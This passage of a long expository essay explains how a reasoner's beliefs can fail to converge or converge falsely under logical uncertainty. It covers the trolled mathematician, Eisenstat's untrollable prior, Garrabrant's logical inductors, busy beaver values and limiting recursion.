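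The halving step works not only on undecidable sentences but also on provable or refutable ones, even though her belief in those converges to the truth when the proof eventually arrives. If x is a theorem with a very long proof, the troll can lower her belief in x to 0.004 and then spend a century showing her statements that have nothing to do with x. Her belief stays at that confident but wrong value until the proof raises it to 1. This long stable period is false convergence, even though every statement she was shown was true.

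### What became of the convergence theorem?

According to Doob's theorem, a Bayesian's belief converges with probability one. The trolled mathematician updates by Bayes' theorem at every step, and yet her belief doesn't converge. After she has learned the statements s₁ to sₙ, her belief in x is

P(x and s₁ and … and sₙ) / P(s₁ and … and sₙ).

No new statement can raise the top or the bottom of this fraction, and neither can fall below zero, so both have limits. If the bottom's limit is above zero, the fraction has a limit too. Her belief can therefore swing forever only if the bottom shrinks to zero, which means her prior gave probability zero to all the statements being true together.

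Suppose each of the troll's steps exactly halves or doubles her odds. Before he began, she would have put the chance that his first ten statements were all true at about 0.2, the most that Davis's formula allows for a fall from 0.8 to 0.004. After hearing them, she puts the chance that the ten statements taking her back up are all true at about 0.005. The whole round trip therefore had a probability of 1 in 1,024 under her prior, and an endless series of round trips has probability zero. She keeps seeing things she thought very unlikely, although they are all theorems that a logically omniscient reasoner would have been certain of from the start.

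A better prior can't fix this. If a computable, coherent prior gave any positive probability to all the theorems being true together, someone could settle every sentence of arithmetic at random, using the prior's probabilities, and have a positive chance of extending Peano arithmetic to a consistent theory that answers every question. Levin's *Forbidden Information* explains that this chance is zero. He contrasts Peano arithmetic with an artificial theory that no program can complete but that random choices complete 99% of the time.

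Every computable mathematician of this kind thus starts out certain that at least one theorem is false, though she doesn't rule out any particular one. Doob's theorem allows exceptions with probability zero, and the truth about arithmetic is one of them. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (2024) describes the exceptions for computable priors more generally. Its main results show that the reasoner converges to the truth in exactly the cases that are random relative to her own prior, in one of several standard senses. The theorems of arithmetic aren't random relative to her prior in any of these senses, because a program can list them and the probability she assigns to the list shrinks to zero as it grows.

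### Who chose these statements?

The mathematician also seems naive, because she treats "x implies t" as a fact that happened to come up, when someone chose it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) describes a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He can say only true things, but he chooses which ones. When he points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds, a sensible buyer also considers what he might have left out.

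The Monty Hall puzzle is the best-known case in which the way a fact is selected changes what one should conclude from it. A car is hidden behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and shows a goat. If she conditions only on the fact that the car isn't behind door 3, she gives doors 1 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each. But if the host always opens a door with a goat other than the one she picked, choosing at random when he has two, she should give door 1 a probability of 1/3 and door 2 a probability of 2/3. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) say that the first calculation uses the wrong space of possibilities because it leaves out the host's rule for choosing doors. They show that conditioning on the bare fact gives the right answer only under a condition that rarely holds, but acknowledge that it isn't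 always clear what the probabilities in the larger space should be.

This helps the mathematician against the troll's basic trick. If she realises that he only picks theorems as t, then when she hears "x implies t" she also learns that t is true. She can move straight to the last column of the table, where her belief in x is back at 0.8.

Demski doubts that this can work in general, because even a simple and predictable troll can defeat her. This troll doesn't look for theorems she doubts. He goes through all the theorems in a fixed order and proves to her that x implies t₁, that x implies t₂, and so on. After n of these, her odds for x are

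P(x and t₁ and … and tₙ) / P(not x).

The top of the fraction shrinks to zero because she gives probability zero to all the theorems being true together. So her belief in x sinks to zero, whatever x is, unless she learns x some other way. To prevent this by predicting the theorems, she would have to become nearly sure of each one before hearing it, fast enough to keep the probability of the whole list above zero. No computable, coherent prior can do that, even if she has far more computing power than the troll and has guessed the program he is running.

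She can protect herself by proving the theorems before he shows them to her, since a known theorem can't surprise her. But this works only if she chooses the order of her search independently of him. If she proves whatever she expects him to say next, he still decides what she learns.

Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* later presented a related observation as a general problem for Bayesian accounts of filtered evidence. Suppose a listener is certain that a speaker is honest, and the speaker will in fact eventually state every theorem. If the listener gave positive probability to the exact sequence of remarks the speaker will make, she would be giving positive probability to all the theorems together, which a computable and coherent listener can't do. So she can't give positive probability to the truth about how the speaker behaves. One commenter on the post said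 that to update perfectly on someone's having said something, the listener must know why they said it, which in the worst case requires knowing everything they will ever say.

Demski's main worry was that mathematicians might be trolling themselves, because anyone searching for proofs has to search in some order, and a bad order does the same harm whoever chose it. Even a fair order will sometimes produce a run of results that all favor the same conclusion. If someone spends ten years deriving strange consequences of a conjecture and none of its negation, she may doubt the conjecture only because of where she looked.

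### A prior that nobody can troll

Demski left open whether a Bayesian could avoid these swings by updating on something other than the statement itself. Updating on the fact that the statement is provable doesn't prevent them. Sam Eisenstat found something to update on that does, and *An Untrollable Mathematician* explains his construction.

The reasoner starts with fixed weights μ, one for each sentence, that are all positive and add up to 1. She imagines drawing sentences endlessly, using these weights as probabilities, and discarding any sentence that contradicts the ones she has already kept by the rules of "and", "or" and "not" alone. Her probability for x is the chance that she ever keeps x.

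Demski and others had already studied priors of this kind. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the sequence as the order in which proofs arrive. When someone proves s to the reasoner at step n, she conditions on "the nth sentence to arrive was s" rather than on "s is true", and then imagines more sentences being drawn from there.

A toy version with four sentences shows how her update differs from an ordinary Bayesian's. Suppose that x, "not x", t and "not t" each have weight 1/4, so her belief in x is 1/2. Someone then proves to her that x implies t. If she next draws x, the answer is "yes". If she draws "not x" or "not t", it is "no". If she draws t, the question stays open with even chances. Her new belief is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2, or 0.375, whereas an ordinary Bayesian who began with four equally likely cases would drop to 0.33.

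The gap widens as the troll goes on. An ordinary Bayesian's belief can shrink towards zero, because each new implication removes part of what is left of x. In Eisenstat's model, x could always be the very next sentence drawn, however many implications the troll has shown her. So until something settles x,

μ(x) ≤ belief in x ≤ 1 − μ(not x).

If x and "not x" each have weight 0.01, her belief in x must stay between 0.01 and 0.99 until she has a proof or a refutation.

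Eisenstat also proved that her belief converges, which the floor and ceiling alone don't guarantee, since it could swing between them forever. Suppose she never sees a sentence x settled. If she runs the imaginary drawing forward, it will almost certainly settle x using only sentences from some large but finite set. Those sentences have only finitely many logical relations among them, so at some point she has learned all of those relations that she ever will. A later theorem that connects x to something outside the set hardly changes her belief in x, because the drawing will almost certainly settle x before it reaches anything outside.

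The argument works for any order of the theorems. Two reasoners who start with the same weights and eventually see the same theorems converge to the same beliefs, even if a troll chose the order for one of them. If they eventually see every logical truth, those beliefs are also fully coherent. This result is stronger than Doob's theorem in one respect, because it doesn't allow even exceptions of probability zero.

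### How much protection is that?

One reader of Demski's illustrated version of the post objected that the floor and ceiling protect very few sentences. The weights add up to 1, so fewer than a hundred sentences can have a weight above 0.01, and only finitely many can be above any other positive threshold. A troll may be able to swing the reasoner's belief in any of the rest across nearly the whole range. The reader also found it unnatural to protect only a few sentences, since arithmetic contains infinite families of sentences that are essentially alike.

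Another reader wondered whether a belief means anything if a troll can push it around within its range. Someone replied in the discussion that the beliefs still come from a probability distribution over consistent possibilities, and that they settle on a single number as theorems accumulate, even for sentences that nobody can prove. This seems right, and it means that a troll can produce only finitely many swings of any given size. But it doesn't fully answer the first objection, because those swings may be almost as wide as possible and nothing limits how long they last. For most sentences, the prior rules out endless swinging but still allows plenty of false convergence.

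In exchange for stability, a reasoner using Eisenstat's prior also learns less from mathematics than people do. The prior treats each theorem as a new draw, limited only by consistency with earlier draws, rather than as evidence of what was true all along. Many computer scientists doubt that P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, partly because so many of the ways it could have been true have turned out not to hold. This reasoning is hard to justify with Eisenstat's prior. The prior handles a hostile sequence safely, but a reasoner using it doesn't learn from a troll's habits. After a thousand statements chosen to count against x, the reasoner still expects the next one to be an ordinary draw from μ.

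Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, tried to let the prior learn more by adding a changing pool of programs that accept or reject lists of sentences within a set running time. Each program stands for a possible regularity in mathematics, such as "whatever this theorem prover prints is true". The reasoner drops programs that reject what she has already seen and uses the rest to judge what could come next. Appel offered only informal arguments that this would work, and he soon noticed a problem with one of them. A program can accept everything seen so far and later reject both a sentence and its negation, so the reasoner may come to expect that a regularity that holds forever will one day fail.

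## Is there a limited reasoner whose beliefs are sure to settle?

In *An Untrollable Mathematician*, the beliefs of Eisenstat's reasoner settle whatever order the theorems arrive in, but the reasoner learns very little from them. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a reasoner that a computer could run, whose beliefs always settle, and that also picks up patterns in mathematics long before it can prove them. They got all of this by requiring only that no efficient trading strategy can exploit the reasoner's beliefs without bound when those beliefs are treated as prices.

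### A market in mathematical sentences

The shares work as they did in Doob's argument, with the reasoner's probability as the price, but now every sentence has a share. Each day the reasoner announces all the prices and must buy or sell at them. A *market* is the whole sequence of daily price lists, and a program must be able to calculate it.

The reasoner also watches a *deductive process*, which adds proven sentences to a list day by day. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner aims to give high prices to sentences that will appear on the list later and low prices to those whose negations will.

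A *trader* is a strategy that places orders each day based on the prices so far, including that day's. The time taken to work out the strategy for day n may grow with n, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists call this polynomial time and treat it as a rough standard of efficiency. Garrabrant and colleagues don't insist on this limit, and a stricter one would give a faster but less capable reasoner.

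On any given day most sentences are still open, so nobody knows exactly what a trader's shares are worth. The definition therefore considers every way of marking sentences true or false that is consistent with the list so far under the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone. Each assignment gives a total value for her cash and shares. She *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A *logical inductor* is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

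Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the amount she could lose grows but stays limited. After that, she gains 50 cents a day forever, so she exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose A costs 20 cents, B costs 30 cents, and the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B alone. Ten shares of each cost $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one must be true, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the prices don't change, she can repeat the trade as often as she likes.

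### Why every price has a limit

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price a logical inductor assigns to each sentence converges to a limit. Their proof uses the same buy-low, sell-high strategy as Doob's proof of the martingale convergence theorem.

If a price never settles, it falls below some level p − ε and rises above p + ε infinitely often, so a trader who buys below the first level and sells above the second gains at least 2ε on each swing. The table shows two such swings using invented prices, with p = 0.70 and ε = 0.05, so she buys below 65 cents and sells above 75.

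| Day | Price | Trade | Cash afterwards | Her worth if the sentence is true | Her worth if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.62 | buys one share | −$0.62 | $0.38 | −$0.62 |
| 35 | $0.78 | sells it | $0.16 | $0.16 | $0.16 |
| 90 | $0.60 | buys one share | −$0.44 | $0.56 | −$0.44 |
| 400 | $0.77 | sells it | $0.33 | $0.33 | $0.33 |

Her worth never falls below −65 cents, and each completed swing adds at least 10 cents. After seven swings she is ahead even if she holds a share that turns out to be worthless. If the swings never stopped, her gains would grow without limit and she would exploit the market. No trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the swings must stop.

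The trader doesn't need to know in advance which levels the price will cross, because there is a separate trader for every pair of fractions. The market must not be exploitable by any of them.

Unlike Doob's theorem, this one has no exceptions, because the argument limits the trader's actual gains rather than her expected gains under the reasoner's prior. The result also holds for any order of theorems that a program can generate. A troll who calculates the day's prices and then picks the most damaging theorem is following such a program, so he can't keep a price swinging forever either.

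### How to find prices that nobody can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues require a trader's orders to change continuously with prices. The trader in the table breaks this rule, because her orders jump from nothing to a whole share as the price falls past 65 cents. A permitted trader might buy nothing at 65 cents, half a share at 64.5 cents and a whole share at 64 cents or less.

They need this rule because a sentence can refer to its own price. Suppose a sentence means "my price today is below 50 cents". It is true at any price below 50 cents, so traders want to buy, and false at 50 cents or more, so they want to sell. If they all switched abruptly at 50 cents, no price would satisfy them. But a trader whose orders change continuously, and who buys at one price and sells at another, must do nothing at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues show that for a series of such sentences,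 one for each day, the price of each sentence on its own day approaches 50 cents as the days go on. The price gets so close that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side of 50 cents it will fall on.

The algorithm lists every polynomial-time trader and gives each one a budget, cutting back any orders that could lose more than that. A trader who exploits a market never loses more than some fixed amount, so a large enough budget doesn't restrict her. The algorithm therefore lists each trader many times, with larger and larger budgets.

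The algorithm then combines the traders into a single firm. The firm adds more traders each day and copies later ones on a smaller and smaller scale to limit its possible losses. If any one trader could exploit the market, the firm could too.

The last step is to find prices at which the firm can't profit. Suppose we raise the price of everything the firm wants to buy and lower the price of everything it wants to sell, keeping each price between zero and one dollar. If the firm's orders change continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys a sentence only at a full dollar and sells one only at zero, so it can't profit from any trade. A computer can only approximate these prices, but the algorithm shrinks the error fast enough to keep the firm's total gain within a fixed limit.

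This shows that the prices exist but doesn't explain much about why a particular belief changes on a particular day. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter presentation of the theory, that the way their reasoner updates isn't very transparent.

### Settling without Bayes' theorem

Each day, a logical inductor solves for a new set of prices, which are its beliefs, instead of applying Bayes' theorem to the previous day's. Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* relates this to the philosophy of Richard Jeffrey, who was uncomfortable with letting an observation raise any probability to 1. A radical probabilist's beliefs obey the laws of probability at each moment, but they don't have to change by Bayesian updating. Logical inductors meet an even weaker standard, because their prices on any given day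 obey those laws only approximately.

Whether a radical probabilist's beliefs must converge depends on which bets count as showing that she is irrational. The traditional test is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is certain to lose her money. The buy-low trader's bets aren't a Dutch book, because the price may never rise again after the trader buys. The logical induction criterion still counts them, because it forbids letting a trader make unlimited gains at limited risk, even if nobody could have known the gains were coming.

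Another way to get convergence is to require that the reasoner's beliefs form a martingale. Doob's theorem then applies whatever caused the beliefs to change, but the weakness that the troll exploited remains.

Logical inductors also come to satisfy a version of this requirement. For any series of sentences that an efficient program can write out, the probability the inductor assigns to the nth sentence on day n approaches, as n grows, its own estimate of the probability it will assign to that sentence at a chosen later date.

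### What the beliefs settle on

A logical inductor settles on the truth about every question that the axioms decide. If the axioms prove a sentence, its price approaches a dollar, because otherwise a trader could wait for the proof and then buy shares at a discount every day. If the axioms refute it, its price approaches zero for the same reason. The limits of the prices are also coherent, meaning that together they obey the laws of probability exactly.

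The price of a sentence that the axioms leave open settles strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this *non-dogmatism* and prove it with a bargain hunter who has one dollar. She spends 50 cents on a share when the price falls to 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls to 25 cents, and so on, halving each time, so she never spends more than her dollar. The axioms can't refute the sentence, so there is always an assignment on which all her shares pay out. If the price sank to zero, she would collect more and more shares and exploit the market. Another bargain hunter, who buys shares in the negation, stops the price from approaching a dollar.

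The convergence theorem doesn't determine where between 0 and 1 the belief ends up. Two logical inductors can receive the same theorems in the same order and still settle on different values for an undecided sentence.

### True, unprovable and never quite believed

If Goldbach's conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, so a disproof eventually appears and a logical inductor's belief in the conjecture goes to 0. If Peano arithmetic proves the conjecture, the belief goes to 1. If the conjecture is true but unprovable in Peano arithmetic, the belief settles somewhere below 1. The theorem doesn't rule out a limit below one half, so the belief could converge to a wrong answer.

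The Bayesian who checked even numbers one at a time did better, because her confidence in a true conjecture climbed towards 1 without a proof. The logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that good reasoners should behave like this for any true universal claim. As a reasoner sees more cases of the claim, eventually reaching each one, her belief in it should approach certainty. Logical inductors don't have this property, which is called *Gaifman inductivity*.

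They lack it because the axioms of arithmetic are true of the ordinary numbers and also of systems that add infinitely large "non-standard" numbers to them. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable, there is such a system in which every ordinary even number is the sum of two primes but some non-standard even number isn't. No theorem will rule that system out, so the bargain hunter who buys "Goldbach's conjecture is false" can always hope to be paid.

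The gap may matter less than it seems, as the consistency of Peano arithmetic illustrates. Gödel showed that the axioms, if consistent, can't prove their own consistency, so a logical inductor never becomes certain of it. But for any sequence of large numbers that a program can compute, however fast they grow, the inductor learns to be nearly certain by day n that no contradiction has a proof shorter than the nth number. It therefore gives the right answer to someone worried about running into a contradiction in practice, even though it stays permanently unsure about all proofs at once.

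Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved a limit on reasoners that give up non-dogmatism and become certain of every true universal claim. If such a reasoner is computable and has some plausible coherence properties, it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some other true statements. These have the form "for every x there is a y". The twin prime conjecture has this form: for every number there is a larger pair of primes two apart. Sawin and Demski proved the theorem in 2013 at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley group where logical induction was later developed, and MIRI's *New report* (2014) summarises it.

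Suppose that a computable reasoner's beliefs all converge, that the limits are coherent, and that every true universal claim whose individual cases a program can check gets a limit of 1. If a statement of the form "for every x there is a y that works" is false, then some particular x has no suitable y. "No y works for this x" is then a true universal claim, so the reasoner's belief in it goes to 1 and, by coherence, her belief in the original statement goes to 0.

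Suppose that all the true statements of this form had limits of at least 0.01. A program could then sort the true ones from the false ones by checking whether the reasoner's current belief is above 0.005. Its verdict on each statement would change only finitely often and end up correct. Computability theory shows that no program can do this for all such statements. So some true ones must have limits below 0.01, and the same argument works for any other threshold.

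A computable reasoner of this kind therefore can't avoid wrong limits by placing more confidence in universal claims, because it would become nearly certain that some more complicated truths are false. Garrabrant and colleagues kept non-dogmatism and gave up Gaifman inductivity. This seems the better choice, since a belief that settles at 0.7 on an unprovable truth does less damage than one that settles at 0.001.

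### How long does it take?

The convergence theorem gives no useful bound on how long beliefs take to settle. If you change every price in a logical inductor to zero on day 23, the result is still a logical inductor. The same is true for any finite number of days, because a trader can gain only a limited amount per share from finitely many days of bad prices.

One could therefore overwrite the price of Goldbach's conjecture with 10 cents for the first billion days, and the market would still meet the definition. If the conjecture has a proof, the price would eventually approach a dollar, but only after a billion days of false convergence. The criterion rules out endless swings but allows a misleading plateau of any finite length.

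The actual algorithm isn't designed to behave so perversely, but Garrabrant and colleagues say its convergence bounds are poor and it is impractical to run. No program could calculate, for every sentence, a day after which the price will be close to its limit. Such a program could be used to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

The algorithm does limit how often a price can swing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the firm copies the buy-low trader from the table at one millionth of her size, that its total gain can't exceed $1, and that its other traders can't lose more than $2 in total. Her copy can then gain at most $3 before the firm exceeds its limit, so she can gain at most $3 million. At 10 cents a swing, this allows 30 million swings from the day she joins the firm. An ideal Bayesian would expect at most 6.5 rises between the same two levels.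 The algorithm also doesn't limit how long each swing lasts, so any one of them could last longer than the age of the universe.

The results for sequences of questions are more encouraging. Imagine a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although this can't be proved from the axioms for all inputs at once. It can be proved for each input by running the program, but the running time grows enormously. On day n a logical inductor has to price the statement that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2, even though the proof may be millions of years away. The price on day n still approaches a dollar as n increases, because otherwise a trader who noticed the pattern could keep buying cheap shares and waiting for them to pay.

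Garrabrant and colleagues describe this as learning the pattern *in a timely manner*. If φₙ is the nth sentence in a series and pₙ is the probability it ought to have, the definition requires that for every margin ε > 0 there is a day N such that

|price of φₙ on day n − pₙ| < ε for all n > N.

They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose results often came without proofs. After verifying enough of these results, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before checking it.

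The definition doesn't limit how large N can be, and it allows any finite number of mistakes before N, so it guarantees nothing about a single question. Goldbach's conjecture can be put into many series of conjectures, but it might be among the early exceptions in all of them.

Questions late enough in a series also have some protection against reversals. If an efficient program can write out both the sentences and the limits of their prices, then the price of φₙ stays close to its limit from day n onwards, with an error that shrinks as n grows. For instance, if every φₙ is a theorem, only finitely many of them can have a price below 90 cents on any day from day n onwards.

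This protection depends on the answers following a pattern that an efficient program can reproduce. The remote digits of π apparently don't follow one, so a reasoner's belief about such a digit can still stay at 10% for a long time, until the digit is calculated.

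## Can a reasoner tell that it has changed its mind for the last time?

A logical inductor's belief in any sentence eventually settles, but no program can work out, for every sentence, when the belief has settled. Determining whether a given computer program will ever stop is a simpler problem that poses the same difficulty without involving probabilities.

A simple procedure eventually settles on the right answer to whether a program ever stops. It runs the program and answers "no" for as long as the program keeps running, then switches to "yes" if the program stops. It changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is always correct. But if the program stops only after a billion steps, the procedure gives the same wrong answer until then, which is false convergence even though the procedure is working as intended.

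A reasoner who has switched to "yes" knows that she will never have to switch back, but one who still answers "no" may already be right or may be a few steps away from changing her mind.

### No rule for how long to wait

No program can calculate, for every program it is given, a number of steps after which "no" is final. Such a program would solve the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program ever stops. One could run the given program for that many steps, then answer "yes" if it had stopped and "no" otherwise. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem.

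We can also prove directly that no program calculates a safe waiting time for every program. Suppose a program W did. A standard technique lets a program refer to its own text, so we could write a program D that uses W to calculate its own waiting time, counts past that number, and stops. D stops after that waiting time, when "no" was supposed to be final, so W's waiting time for D is wrong.

A safe waiting time still exists for each program. If the program stops at step 500, waiting 500 steps is enough, and if it never stops, no waiting is needed. But no general method can find a safe waiting time for every program.

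### The five-state busy beaver

The mathematician Tibor Radó turned this into a game in 1962. It uses Turing machines, simple computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. The machine's current state and the symbol it reads determine what it does next. Radó defined S(n) as the largest number of steps that any machine with n states and two symbols takes before halting, if it starts on a blank tape and halts at all.

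S(n) is exactly the waiting time we wanted. If an n-state machine is still running after S(n) steps, it will run forever. So no program can calculate S(n) for every n, although people have worked out the first few values:

| States | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(n) | 1 | 6 | 21 | 107 | 47,176,870 |

The last value comes from a five-state machine that Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found in 1989. A person who followed this machine by hand at one step per second would answer "it never halts" for about a year and a half before it halted.

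Marxen and Buntrock knew that their machine halted, but not whether another one ran longer before halting. An online collaboration proved in 2024 that none does, using software called a proof assistant to check every step. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) explain in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* how the proof covers 181,385,789 machines. Almost all of the collaboration's methods for showing that a machine never halts involve searching for a set of configurations that includes the starting one but no halting one, and that the machine can't leave.

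So a reasoner can sometimes know that "no" is final, but she learns this from a proof, not from waiting. Waiting can be useless even for recognising a simple loop. Skelet #1, one of the five-state machines, starts repeating itself only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps of apparent chaos.

There isn't always a proof that a machine will run forever. According to *TMBR* (2026), the monthly bulletin on the bbchallenge wiki, one contributor has built a 372-state machine that never halts, although Peano arithmetic can't prove this. Stronger axioms can prove it but leave other machines undecided. For ordinary set theory, Blanchard and colleagues cite a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in the axioms. If set theory is consistent, the machine runs forever, but set theory can't prove that it does.

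Goldbach's conjecture fits the same pattern. A 25-state machine tests one even number after another and halts only if it finds a counterexample. Someone who knew S(25) could in principle settle the conjecture without a clever proof by running the machine for that many steps, but no physical computer could run for anywhere near that long.

Even S(6) is far out of reach. The best lower bound in the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* dates from June 2025:

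S(6) > 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10.

The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. The bound is built from three towers of tens. The first is about eight tens high, the height of the second is the value of the first, and the height of the third is the value of the second. Some six-state machine runs for more steps than the value of the third tower and then halts. Until it halts, its observer has no counterexample to the claim that it never will.

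### Right in the end, but never sure

The procedure for halting belongs to a much larger family. Putnam (1965), in "Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski", asked what happens if a decision procedure may change its answer any finite number of times and need not signal when it has finished. E. Mark Gold studied the same idea in "Limiting Recursion", in the same issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. A class of questions is *decidable in the limit* if some procedure changes its answer only finitely often on each question and ends on the right one.

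If f(x, t) is the procedure's answer to question x at time t, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the requirement is that

lim f(x, t) = 1 as t → ∞ if the answer to x is "yes", and 0 if it is "no".

Putnam described such questions as decidable by "empirical" means. Someone who always trusts the latest answer makes only finitely many mistakes, but even after the last one, he wrote, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

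By Shoenfield's limit lemma, a class of questions is decidable in the limit exactly when a program with access to a halting oracle could answer each of them for certain. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that correctly answers any question about whether a program halts.

One half of the proof replaces the oracle with guesses. Whenever the program would consult the oracle about some other program, the guess is "it never halts" unless that program has already halted, and the guess changes if the program halts later. The first guess eventually becomes correct for good, which settles what the second consultation is about, so the second guess eventually becomes correct for good too, and so on. The program consults the oracle only finitely many times on any one question, so eventually all the guesses are correct and the final answer stops changing.

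The other half shows that a reasoner with the halting oracle can know when she has finished. Suppose a procedure is right in the limit and its current answer is "yes". She can write a program that continues the procedure and halts as soon as the answer changes, then ask the oracle whether this program halts. If it does, she runs it until the answer changes and asks again about the new answer. Because the answer changes only finitely many times, the oracle will eventually reply that the program never halts, and the answer at that point is final and correct.

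For a reasoner who follows a program in a static world, "Will I ever change my mind again?" is therefore a halting question about her own deliberation. She can treat it like any other, by assuming that each answer is final until she changes it. This makes her right in the limit about having finished, but she can't use it to tell when she has reached that limit.

The lemma concerns rules that work for every question in an infinite class. For any single yes/no question, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. So the theory rules out a general test for whether a debate is over, but it doesn't show that nobody could ever know a particular debate was over.

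### Questions that defeat every such procedure

Some classes of questions aren't even decidable in the limit. One such class is questions about whether a given program halts on every number it could take as input. Suppose a procedure G always eventually settled on the right answer. Then we could write a program D that, given a number n, runs G on D itself and halts once G has output "no" n times.

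If G settles on "yes", it has answered "no" only a finite number of times, say seven. D then never halts on input 8, so the right answer is "no". If G settles on "no", it answers "no" infinitely often, so D halts on every input and the right answer is "yes". So G must either settle on the wrong answer or keep changing its answer forever.

Such questions typically have the form "for every x there is a y", as the twin prime conjecture does. A natural procedure for that conjecture answers "yes" each time it finds a new pair of twin primes and drifts back to "no" during the gaps. If there are infinitely many pairs and the gaps are long enough, the procedure never settles. A reasoner whose beliefs always converge, such as a logical inductor, avoids these endless swings, but on some questions of this form it must fail to approach certainty in the true answer.

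### Counting changes of mind

Some questions that are decidable in the limit need more changes of mind than others. Putnam also considered procedures that change their answer at most k times, where k is the same for every question in the class. He proved that these procedures can answer exactly the questions that combine a fixed number of halting questions using "and", "or" and "not".

Suppose someone wants to know whether exactly one of two programs halts. She starts with "no", switches to "yes" when one halts, and returns to "no" if the other halts too, so she changes her answer at most twice. If she wanted to know whether an odd number of ten programs halt, she might change it up to ten times.

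On other questions, the reasoner changes its mind only finitely many times, but the procedure sets no fixed limit on how many. To judge whether S(n) is even, for example, a reasoner could use the longest run found so far. For five states, the record was 134,467 steps in 1983, which suggests "no", and has been 47,176,870 since 1989, which suggests "yes". For each n, the record can be broken only finitely many times, but that number may grow with n.

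Formal learning theory, which the philosopher Kevin Kelly applied to scientific method, measures how hard a question is by the number of retractions it may require. It also gives a reason to start with the simpler hypothesis. Suppose a person first guesses that a program will halt. If it keeps running, she must eventually switch to "no", or she will always be wrong about programs that never halt. If it then halts, she must switch back. She may therefore need two retractions, whereas she would need at most one if she started with "no". Kelly argues that this kind of efficiency, rather than any assumption that the world is simple, justifies Ockham's razor.

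A reasoner can also know that she has finished if she knows a strict cap on how many times her procedure changes its answer. If the cap is three and the procedure has changed its answer three times, her present answer is final. This is why the answer "yes, it halted" is certain. But if the procedure has changed its answer only twice, she can't rule out a third change, however long she waits. The limits on an ideal Bayesian's swings don't allow this inference, because they apply to the average, and any particular trajectory may exceed them.

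### A cap on movement doesn't give a deadline

When beliefs are probabilities, a change of mind corresponds to a large move, meaning a change of at least some stated size ε. A cap on the number of large moves gives no information about when they end.

Suppose we number all computer programs and keep a score that starts at zero. We add 1/2 when program 1 halts, 1/4 when program 2 halts, and 1/2ⁿ when program n halts. The score never falls and never exceeds 1, so it can't rise by 0.1 more than ten times. But if a rule could tell us, for any n, when the score was less than 1/2ⁿ below its limit, we would know that none of the first n programs could halt after that time, because that would add at least 1/2ⁿ. The rule would then solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The successive scores form what is called a Specker sequence.

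In less artificial cases too, we can limit the number of moves without being able to calculate when they end. An ergodic average is the average result of an operation repeated more and more times, such as the share of time that a moving particle has spent in one half of a box. Avigad and Rute (2012), in *Oscillation and the mean ergodic theorem for uniformly convex Banach spaces*, cite a theorem that limits the number of moves of size ε to 625/ε² for a broad class of these averages, if the starting quantity has size 1. For moves of size 0.1, the limit is 62,500. Yet Avigad, Gerhardy and Towsner (2007), in *Local stability of ergodic averages*, constructed an example in which no program can calculate how long the averages take to settle. They also showed that this time can be calculated from the size of the limit, but, as with S(n), no program can supply that extra number in general.

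*Fluctuations, effective learnability and metastability in analysis* (Kohlenbach and Safarik, 2013) ranks several kinds of information about convergence by strength. The strongest is a waiting time after which the sequence stays within a given margin. A cap on the number of large moves is weaker. A procedure for guessing the waiting time, with a cap on how often it must revise its guess, is weaker still.

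To see how these last two differ, suppose a belief stays at 0.5 until a program halts, then swings once for every step the program took, then stops moving. A learner needs to revise her estimate of the waiting time only once, because once the program halts, she can work out when the swings will end. But nobody has a general way to calculate a cap on the number of swings in advance, since that would also cap how long the program can run before halting. The weakest kind of information in the ordering is a way of finding long quiet stretches.

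### What a quiet stretch can prove

The existence of long quiet stretches is called *metastability*, a name that Tao (2007), in *Soft analysis, hard analysis, and the finite convergence principle*, credits to Jennifer Chayes. A trajectory is metastable if, for every margin ε > 0 and every rule g that assigns a later time g(n) to each time n, there is some n such that

|p(s) − p(t)| < ε for all s and t between n and g(n).

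The rule g determines how long the quiet stretch must last. If g(n) = 10n, it must last from some year n until year 10n. We could equally well ask for one that lasts until year n^1,000,000.

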